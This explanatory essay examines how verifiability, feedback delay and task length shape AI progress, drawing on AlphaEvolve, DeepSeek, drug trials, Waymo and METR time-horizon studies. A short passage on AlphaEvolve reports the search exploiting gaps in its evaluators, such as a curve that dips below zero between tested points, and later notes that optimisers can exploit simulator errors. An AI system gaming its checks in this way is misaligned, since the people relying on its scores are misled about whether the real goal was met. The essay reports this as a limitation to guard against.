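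Mathematics and coding have both progressed quickly since then. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, note that Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI had models at gold-medal standard. The Olympiad requires full proofs, so graders can't just compare a number with an answer key. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a system described below had helped mathematicians solve some of Paul Erdős's open problems.

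In coding, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed most of its attempts at METR's tasks in 2025. By June 2026, even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was longer than any of those tasks, though the estimate was very uncertain. Verifiable rewards were not the only cause of these gains, since developers were also using more computing power and better base models. Coding scores also overstate how much of a developer's job the models can do, as METR's study with project maintainers showed.

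### Search without retraining

A checker can also guide a search while the language model itself stays the same. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. The user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs a program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. Propose: a language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes modified versions of them.
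2. Score: the evaluator runs each new program.
3. Keep: the system stores the programs with their scores, and the better ones serve as starting points for the next round.

DeepSeek's training used the scores to change the model itself, which then applied what it had learned to new questions. In AlphaEvolve, the scores change only the collection of programs.

For packing problems, Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for packings, rather than programs that output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best packing found so far, and its score is the quality of the packing it finds. A call to a language model is slow and expensive compared with checking a packing, but a single call produces a search program that can test millions of candidates.

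Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in eleven dimensions without overlapping, a new record. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. The company is reporting on its own product, but anyone with a computer can check the arrangement of spheres. Outsiders have no such way to check the company's claim that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

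The larger study by Georgiev and colleagues covered 67 problems and included the failures. Its authors include the mathematician Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, who helped develop AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. On one easy problem, a cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on the same idea, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This suggests that much of the success comes from the method rather than anything private to Google.

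The details of the score made a large difference, which illustrates Wei's fifth property. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. If the score counts touching pairs, two cylinders that nearly touch earn no more than two that are far apart, so the search gets no signal that it is getting close. Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful.

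The system also exploited gaps in its evaluators. Suppose a solution must be a curve that never drops below zero, and the evaluator tests this at a thousand points. A strong search may find a curve that dips below zero between those points.

Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if experts can quickly write an evaluator that runs but need much longer to write one that gives its highest score to what they want.

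### When one answer is enough

Developers normally test a trained system on questions it has not seen, to check for overfitting, where a system has memorised its training questions and is useless on new ones. Wei points out that overfitting does no harm when the aim is to solve one particular problem. A program that finds the best packing of 11 hexagons, for example, doesn't need to be any good at packing 12. The system is trained on the same problem it is meant to solve, and once it has found the answer, people can use that answer without the system.

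Not needing to generalise removes one of the main difficulties of machine learning, but only for certain goals. A correct arrangement of spheres stays correct, whereas a scheduling rule for data centres must also work on future jobs. Even a search that doesn't need to generalise to other problems can overfit to a faulty evaluator, as with the curve that dips between test points.

Mathematicians often want a pattern that holds for infinitely many cases, but an evaluator can test only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues used the AI system AlphaEvolve to search for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. They worked in finite spaces whose size depends on a prime number, and scored each program AlphaEvolve produced on many large primes to favour constructions that might work for all of them. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction slightly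 smaller than the best known for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a proof-checking program could verify.

In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed examples, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand. The search's evaluator had worked in both cases, but it could only show that a construction was valid for the primes it tried.

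### Contests as checkers for a whole field

An agreed score also helps researchers learn from each other's results. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* describes the usual arrangement, which the linguist Mark Liberman named the common task framework. It consists of public training data, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a neutral referee who automatically scores their entries on data the competitors have never seen.

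The framework began as a way to guard against hype. In the 1960s John Pierce, a research manager at Bell Labs, reviewed American work on machine translation and judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit". Funding collapsed and stayed near zero for decades. Pierce had similar doubts about speech recognition. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), Charles Wayne restarted funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and no other kind of programme could have won support in America at the time.

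His agency was DARPA, which funds research for the US military. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes the plan for one of the first rounds of tests. Researchers agreed on the plan in autumn 1986, and the tests used recordings from a shared speech database as well as live speakers. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, a government body that had no competing system. Speech recognition suits this kind of testing because a program can compare a transcript with the correct one and count the wrong, missing and extra words.

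The contests exposed exaggeration. They also lowered the barriers to entry and sped up communication between researchers, according to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). Liberman, whom Donoho quotes, found that error rates typically fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. At 10% a year, an error rate far above its floor would halve in under seven years. Most of the improvement comes from many small steps, which researchers could hardly detect without a common test.

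Donoho (2023) draws on this history in *Data Science at the Singularity* to argue that a field speeds up dramatically when it has shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and contests with a public ranking. A researcher can then reproduce a rival's result within minutes, change something, and see at once whether the score improves. If one of the three is missing, the process stalls. Exploratory data analysis has data and code but no defined task. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict people's film choices, had data and a ranking, but teams couldn't build on each other's code. In clinical research, patient data are often private.

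Donoho goes further and argues that these practices matter more than any particular technique. He thinks other methods could have brought many of the same improvements even if deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) had not taken off in 2012, since earlier contests had driven great progress in recognising faces, fingerprints and voices without it. His case rests on examples, and we can't test what would have happened without deep learning.

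Donoho's own examples complicate his account, because they show that a field can progress far with shared data and a neutral score but without shared code. He credits DARPA's contests with much of the progress behind today's voice recognition and machine translation, even though some of the early contests let teams keep their methods secret. More recently, *CodeEvolve*'s developers could compare their results with AlphaEvolve's published scores without access to Google's system.

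It is also uncertain whether contests cause fast progress. A field can hold a contest only if it can already define a good score, and the same score makes it easier to train systems, so fields with contests might have advanced quickly without them. Donoho points to contests outside machine learning, including one on reconstructing signals in chemistry and one on finding subgroups of patients who respond differently to a drug. These show that other fields can run contests, but not that contests sped up their progress. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists a published reply to his article whose title is a question about whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning.

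Contests also have drawbacks. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) complains that papers in his field offer less and less insight even as the numbers they report improve, and that the literature is turning into a "giant leaderboard". A winning entry may also not be useful, as with the algorithm that won the Netflix prize, which Netflix never put into service.

### How well does the law hold up?

Wei's law uses the word "proportional" loosely, since he gives no scale for verifiability or for ease of training. A proper test would use tasks of equal difficulty, length and data, vary only the speed or accuracy of the check, and measure how much training each task needs. Mahmoud and colleagues come fairly close by comparing two rubric judges. The less accurate judge did more damage, which supports Wei's point about noise, but two judges are too few to show the shape of the relationship.

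Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, so they provide almost no basis for judging whether AI progresses more slowly on hard-to-check tasks. DeepSeek's work provides better evidence because it compares quickly checked tasks with slower or vaguer ones for the same model.

The prediction that AI will solve everything easy to verify also depends on its qualifier, "possible to solve". Hash functions turn any input into a short code, and cryptographers design them so that nobody can work out the input from the code. A computer can check a proposed input in far less than a second, but a wrong guess doesn't help it find a better one. Wei could reply that the task is not possible in practice, but if failure on an easily checked task always counts as proof that the task was impossible, no result could ever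 contradict the prediction.

AlphaEvolve's results varied widely even among tasks that could all be scored automatically. Georgiev and colleagues found that it did best when the score rose smoothly towards a solution, and that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new idea. It also did better when experts used it. In one experiment, it got stuck on a weak construction, then improved immediately when the researchers told it that a better one of a particular size was possible, even though the evaluator hadn't changed.

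Attempts to find an example are also easier to score than attempts to prove that none exists. A system can show that 593 spheres can touch a central one by finding a single arrangement, and it can score every attempt along the way. Showing that 594 cannot requires ruling out every possible arrangement. A computer can check a finished proof of that, but a partial proof is much harder to score. Georgiev and colleagues report that in many of their problems, AlphaEvolve could work on only one of these two tasks.

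Finally, a perfect checker teaches a system nothing if every attempt fails. In DeepSeek's formula, 16 equal rewards have no spread, so no attempt stands out and the question gives the model nothing to learn from. (The same is true if all 16 succeed.) If the model has a probability p of solving a question, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, which was R1-Zero's starting average on AIME, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 93%. This falls to 15% if the chance per attempt is 1%, and to about one in 600 if it is 0.01%. Wei suggests that developers can turn pass-or-fail results into a continuous reward by averaging over many examples, but this doesn't help while every attempt fails. In that case, they can start with easier questions, give credit for partial progress,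 or begin with a model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek did the last of these, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the base model's ability to make plausible attempts to the large amount of maths and code in its training data.

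## What happens when checking is slow or expensive?

DeepSeek could give its model 5.3 million practice attempts because a program checked each one almost instantly. Nobody could do that in a field where each check means running a chemical synthesis for a week or following patients for years. Even if such checks are perfectly reliable, they are too slow and expensive for a system to learn by trial and error alone.

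### The arithmetic of delay

In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) call feedback delay the "feedback information loop". They note that AlphaGo Zero learned from about 4.9 million games, each scored in under a second. They take a million checks as a low estimate of what such methods need, and a thousand as an idealistic one. The table shows how long each number of checks would take if the checks had to run one at a time.

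| Time per check | A thousand checks | A million checks |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| One minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| One hour | Six weeks | 114 years |
| One day | 2.7 years | About 2,700 years |
| One week | 19 years | About 19,000 years |

Rozanov and colleagues conclude that long delays put a fundamental limit on methods that learn from data alone. They estimate that checking a chemical synthesis takes from under an hour to several weeks, and that checking a new recipe for training a language model can take months.

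The problem is smaller than the table suggests for methods that run many checks at once. DeepSeek's training had 10,400 steps, and the 512 attempts within each step didn't depend on one another. If each check took an hour and the company could run all 512 at the same time, the checking would take about 14 months, instead of the 600 years it would take to run them one at a time. If each check took a week, the checking would still take 200 years, because each step has to wait for the results of the last.

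Delay also matters less if someone has already made the slow measurements. Rozanov and colleagues count protein structure prediction among the problems with feedback in under a second, but feedback is that fast only because laboratories had already determined the structures AlphaFold learned from.

For a search with a fixed deadline, Rozanov and colleagues give two formulas. If there is time B in total, each check takes time τ, and k checks can run at once, the number of checks is

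M = kB/τ.

If each candidate independently has a probability p of being good enough, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

Suppose a check takes a week, the deadline is a year away, and one candidate in 10,000 works. A laboratory that can run 1,000 checks at once can check 52,000 candidates in the year and has a 99% chance of finding one that works. A laboratory that can run only 10 at once can check 520 and has a 5% chance. The smaller laboratory can catch up if it has a better way of choosing candidates.

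| Chance that a candidate works | 10 checks at once | 1,000 checks at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p × M. Making the first guesses 100 times better therefore helps about as much as running 100 times as many checks in parallel, or cutting the time per check from a week to under two hours. The costs can be very different. At $1,000 a check, the large laboratory spends $52 million, while the small one spends $520,000 plus the cost of improving its guesses.

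The second formula leaves out learning. A team that studies each week's results before choosing the next candidates has 52 chances a year to improve its guesses, however many checks it runs at once. Running more checks in parallel gives the team more information each week, but it can revise its guesses more often only if each check takes less time.

### An experiment with GPU programs

Rozanov and colleagues propose dealing with long delays by building in expert knowledge, which raises p. They tried this on 100 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark in which a language model writes kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip (GPU). Each kernel has to produce the same output as a standard version and preferably run faster. Checking a kernel takes 2 to 30 minutes, because a computer has to compile it (translate it into machine code), run it and time it.

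In the baseline method, the model gets the result of its attempt and tries again. In the alternative, human experts split the goal into ordered stages: the kernel must compile, run without errors, give the right answer, match the standard version's speed, and double that speed. The model then gets a prompt about the first stage it failed.

With these staged prompts, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 21% to 33% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model in the test, and from 9% to 20% for DeepSeek V3.1. Speed was harder to improve, and no model matched the standard version's speed on more than 11% of tasks. The smallest models gained less reliably, and Qwen3-4B's share fell from 5% to 2%.

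The experiment compared two ways of prompting but did not vary the delay, so it can't show that longer delays make expert knowledge more valuable. A direct test would artificially slow the checks from a minute to an hour to a day and measure whether the advantage of the staged prompts grew.

Rozanov and colleagues compared models that had learned from different amounts of code. The staged prompts raised the share of correct kernels from 2% to 12% for a general Qwen model, but only from 22% to 23% for a version with extra training on code. They take this as a sign that expert knowledge matters most when data is scarce, which is plausible. But the extra training raised the share more than the prompts did, so the result also supports learning from data wherever there is enough of it.

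### Drug discovery

Researchers test a possible drug on molecules and cells, then usually on animals, then on people in three phases, and the tests get slower and more expensive along the way. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which draws on the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives several months to two years for Phase 2 and one to four years for Phase 3. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only around 12% of candidates, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story. Companies can't afford to try everything on patients, so much depends on how well the cheap early tests predict the results of the expensive later ones.

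Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, call this predictive validity. They measure it as the correlation ρ between how candidates rank on an early test and how they rank on the outcome that matters. In their main model, test scores and true quality both follow bell curves. A candidate that scores y standard deviations above average on the test is then, on average,

ρ × y

standard deviations above average in true quality.

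Suppose a company tests molecules and picks from the top thousandth, which begins 3.09 standard deviations above the average score. If the correlation between test score and true quality, ρ, is 0.4, a molecule at that cut-off has an expected true quality 1.24 standard deviations above average. Screening ten times as many molecules lets the company raise the cut-off to 3.72, which raises the expected quality to 1.49. Improving the test so that ρ is 0.5, while screening the original number of molecules, raises it to 1.55. If ρ is only 0.1, screening 10,000 times as many molecules raises the expected quality from 0.31 to just 0.52.

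Scannell and Bosley measured the effect by the share of selected candidates that turn out to be good. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 did more than screening ten times as many candidates. Combining several weak tests was a poor substitute for using one strong test. When a tenth of all candidates were good, finding a good one required screening 14 candidates with a single test at a correlation of 0.9, 70 with three tests at 0.6, and about 739 with four tests at 0.3. More than half of the candidates that passed all four tests were still bad.

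The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously. DNA sequencing, for example, became over a billion times faster from the 1970s onward. One hypothesis is that the industry sped up its screening while the average predictive validity of its tests declined. Validity could have declined because the best laboratory models of a disease lead to good treatments, after which few researchers need those models. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect, because companies never measure the predictive validity of most of their tests. But there are other signs that early findings are a weak guide. *Managing risks in drug discovery* cites an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, in which only six held up.

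AI has so far mainly sped up the early stages of drug development. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), Novo Nordisk reports needing about three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of eight, with each round taking four weeks instead of eight. If the rounds run one after another, the total falls from 64 weeks to about 12. This large gain comes from both better guesses and faster checks, but the industry's lobby group puts the whole path to market at 10 to 15 years. The consultancy McKinsey, which KSL cites, also found that investment in AI drug discovery goes mostly to tasks such as molecule design, where the technology works best, and less to the trials that slow the industry down.

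Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the AI-designed drug closest to approval. Takeda, its owner, has results from nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027. In two Phase 3 trials, 33.4% and 25.2% of patients on the drug had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*. The figures for placebo were around 1%. In a later trial against a rival pill, zasocitinib cleared the skin of more than 2.5 times as many patients, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. How much credit AI deserves is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

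AI played a clearer part in developing rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The Phase 2a trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* by PUMCH, the hospital whose team ran it. MedPath reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose it lists and fell by 20 on placebo. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and the disease progresses over years. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reported the start of the larger trial in July.

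A few good drugs can't show whether AI-designed candidates succeed more often than others. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a Phase 2 advancement rate of 45% for biotech companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the whole industry, but the data are limited. Those companies may also have chosen easier problems. Some AI candidates have failed in trials, and as of October 2026 none had full FDA approval.

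### Proving that a car is safe

A self-driving car gets quick feedback on most of its driving, such as whether it stayed in its lane. Evidence on whether it kills fewer people than human drivers comes very slowly, because deaths are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly the same risk would have a probability of

e^(−n/100,000,000)

of driving n miles without a fatal crash. At 300 million miles this is 5%. So the fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as people. If it does have fatal crashes, or is only slightly safer than people, it needs many more miles.

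In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe before their public release.

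Waymo has since driven those hundreds of millions of miles, mostly by carrying passengers. In September 2026 it published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The analysis reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

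The result for serious injuries rests on very few crashes. Waymo's safety data to March 2026, covering about 221 million miles, show 47 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. That is a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, but a flawed comparison could explain part of it. Waymo did the analysis itself, and its cars drive only on city roads it has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. Quartz also reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data.

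None of these figures isolates deaths, so they don't settle the hardest question that Kalra and Paddock raised. The system also changes as the miles accumulate. Waymo is now fitting its sixth-generation driving system to a new model of car, and miles driven by earlier versions are weaker evidence about the new one. Most of the existing evidence came from carrying the public, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's view that companies could not get enough beforehand.

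### Getting answers sooner

A simulator can replace a slow check with a fast calculation. The start-up BioinvestGPT, for example, simulates drug trials on virtual patients. KSL reports that in July 2026 the company gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before their results were known, and that five of the first six were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, so the result is promising but only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

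The failed forecast was for pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers blood levels of lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle. The simulation predicted a benefit, but in the real trial the drug did not reduce heart attacks and strokes. Rozanov and colleagues give a general reason to expect such errors. A simulator of a poorly understood process has to learn from real results, and there are few of them when each takes weeks or years. A system that searches for the best design in the simulator may then find designs that score well only because the simulator is wrong, just as AlphaEvolve found gaps in its evaluators.

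Pelacarsen also shows the danger of relying on early indicators, which people can measure long before the outcome they care about. Animal studies can mislead in the same way. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised human trials.

Early results can also mislead because there are so few of them. In October 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that a cancer drug designed with AI had a 40% response rate at its highest dose. Two of five patients had responded, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Across the wider range of doses in the same announcement, four of 22 patients (18%) responded.

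In driving, the obvious early indicator is the number of crashes of any kind. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) calculated from the report's graph that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates with 95% confidence. A hundred cars could drive that in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags would keep preventing crashes from becoming fatal, whoever was driving. But total crashes are a good guide to deaths only if self-driving cars have the same mix of minor and severe crashes as people do. A car that rarely scraped a bumper but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at high speed would look safer than it was. Waymo's figures show no sign of this so far, since serious-injury crashes have fallen by more than injury crashes overall.

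Automated laboratories use robots to run real experiments. The robots can run more experiments at once and keep working overnight, which raises k and lowers τ in the formula. Drug companies are still working to connect these laboratories closely to AI. Robert Plenge, the research chief at Bristol Myers Squibb, told Reuters that tying the company's models into laboratory automation was "the next area". Robots can cut the time samples spend waiting for a technician, but they can't make a disease progress faster or shorten a reaction that takes a day.

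An automated laboratory can also produce misleading results in bulk. If a machine measures a molecule's effect by how brightly a sample glows, a molecule that glows by itself will score well, and an AI system choosing the next experiments may propose more like it. A second test that works differently can catch the error. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a second test helped most when it predicted the final outcome well and had little correlation with the first. A second test that largely repeated the first and predicted the outcome poorly could make the selection worse than the first test alone.

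## Why are long tasks harder to learn and to carry out?

Long tasks are hard to carry out because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake that ruins the result. They are also hard to learn because the learner has to improve every step using a single judgment of the final result. These problems are separate, since a pocket calculator can do millions of sums without error even though it never learned how to do them.

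### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε however the others went, and any failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then

(1 − ε)^n.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the longest task that a system completes with probability s. If p = 1 − ε is the accuracy per step, that length is

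H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 99% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, but the gain looks trivial on a single-step benchmark. Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't.

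One experiment tested execution on its own with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

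To find out why accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors they added, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the most plausible way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

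Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four additions when it answered directly, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps. Adding up numbers from a list is far simpler than most work, though, and Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

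The gap between the formula and actual results is bigger for linked maths questions. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school-level questions so that each answer supplied a number for the next. A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, answered 82.8% of single questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it should have completed 68.5% of two-question chains and 56.8% of three-question chains, but it completed 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that keeping track of intermediate results is a separate skill, which a model can lack even if it is good at each step.

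Dividing each success rate by the one before it gives the chance of getting through each additional question, which was 42%, 57%, 33% and 53% for the second through fifth questions. All four are far below 83%, but they don't fall steadily, so most of the loss seems to come from having to link questions at all. Some may also come from the questions themselves, since a number carried over from another problem can make a question stranger than the original.

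The formula also applies only if every error is fatal. If a system notices and repairs a share r of its errors in time, the error rate that matters is ε(1 − r). A system that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten can do 693 steps instead of 69, the same gain as making a tenth as many errors. How easily a system can repair its errors depends on the domain. A program that crashes shows that something is wrong while there is still time to fix it, but a misread clause in a contract may cause no visible trouble until the end. Evaluability therefore matters during a task as well as after it. Sinha and colleagues found that telling a model to check its own work only partly stopped errors from leading to more errors.

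### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

Nobody can count the steps in most real work, so researchers often measure a task by how long it takes a person. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied the idea of compounding error to METR's results on software and research tasks. He supposed that an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, for example by writing and running code) has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

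2^(−t/T),

where T is its 50% time horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to be about a seventieth as long as T.

The data fitted this model reasonably well at first. It implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% time horizon. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which is within the margin of error.

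In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who allowed the failure rate to change during a task. The formula becomes

2^(−(t/T)^k),

where k = 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower k means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the success rates that these values imply.

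| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times T | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times T | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicted, and worse on short ones. People's success declines even more slowly as tasks get longer, perhaps because they recover better from mistakes.

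But the failure rate can also fall without any recovery from mistakes. If some tasks are much easier per minute than others, the average across all of them will show the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Results from repeated attempts suggest that this explains much of the fall. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when the same AI repeated the same task in METR's data, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

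If agents mostly failed through random slips, running the same agent again would change the result more often than it does. Many failures must come from something in the task that the agent consistently can't do. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle, which also makes them harder, but trying again does little to help.

### One verdict for a long attempt

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. If a system succeeds with probability p, the average information in each verdict is

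−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed and about 0.08 bit when 1% do, because a failure that everyone expected teaches very little. Lengthening a task makes success rarer, so each verdict carries less, and it also makes each attempt more expensive.

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with learning from text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a model learns to predict text, each token provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a model might write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before learning whether it succeeded, which provides under 0.0001 bit per token. Ord guesses that the longest software tasks models could then do took a million tokens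 per attempt. He concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as text prediction. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that a model needs much more computing to write a long text than to read one, which widens the gap.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Knowing whether a proof is right may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of an online comment. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold even though its practice attempts yielded at most 5.3 million bits (less than 700 kilobytes) about which answers were correct. It had already learned a great deal of mathematics from text, so this feedback only had to make its better habits more common.

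Ord suspects that scarce information limits breadth more than depth. Reinforcement learning took DeepMind's programs far beyond human level at Go and at Atari video games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. That is a serious drawback for a general-purpose model but may hardly matter for a narrow system.

Even when an attempt's outcome provides a full bit of information, it doesn't show which step deserves credit. The usual solution is to average over many attempts. If games that include a certain move are lost more often, training makes that move less likely. Suppose a system makes a certain choice in half its games, and the choice raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, from about 45% to 55%. It takes roughly 400 games to distinguish this effect from luck. If the choice adds only 1 point, it takes roughly 40,000 games, because the number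 needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Most single choices in a long task change the result very little, so their effects take many attempts to detect.

Researchers disagree about how fast the cost of such training grows. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord studied charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's score on AIME questions rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computing to answer them, but only from about 33% to 66% when it had 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in computing at the time of use would take 10,000 times as much training. He concluded in November 2025 that cheap gains from this kind of training were nearly over.

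Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's argument rests on very little data, much of it read off charts with few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. It cites smaller-scale research in which an improved training method gained more than twice as much as a standard one from the same increase in computing. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. Epoch AI agrees, however, that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which cost more to produce. Ord's figure of 10,000 reasonably describes OpenAI's early reasoning models on one maths contest, but it is a poor basis for predicting what later methods can do.

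### Why some long tasks are easy to learn

The number of steps in a task can be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Suppose a game lasts 100 moves, with four options at each. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible games, more than a computer could ever try. But if a player can find the right move by looking three moves ahead, they only need to consider 64 sequences each time.

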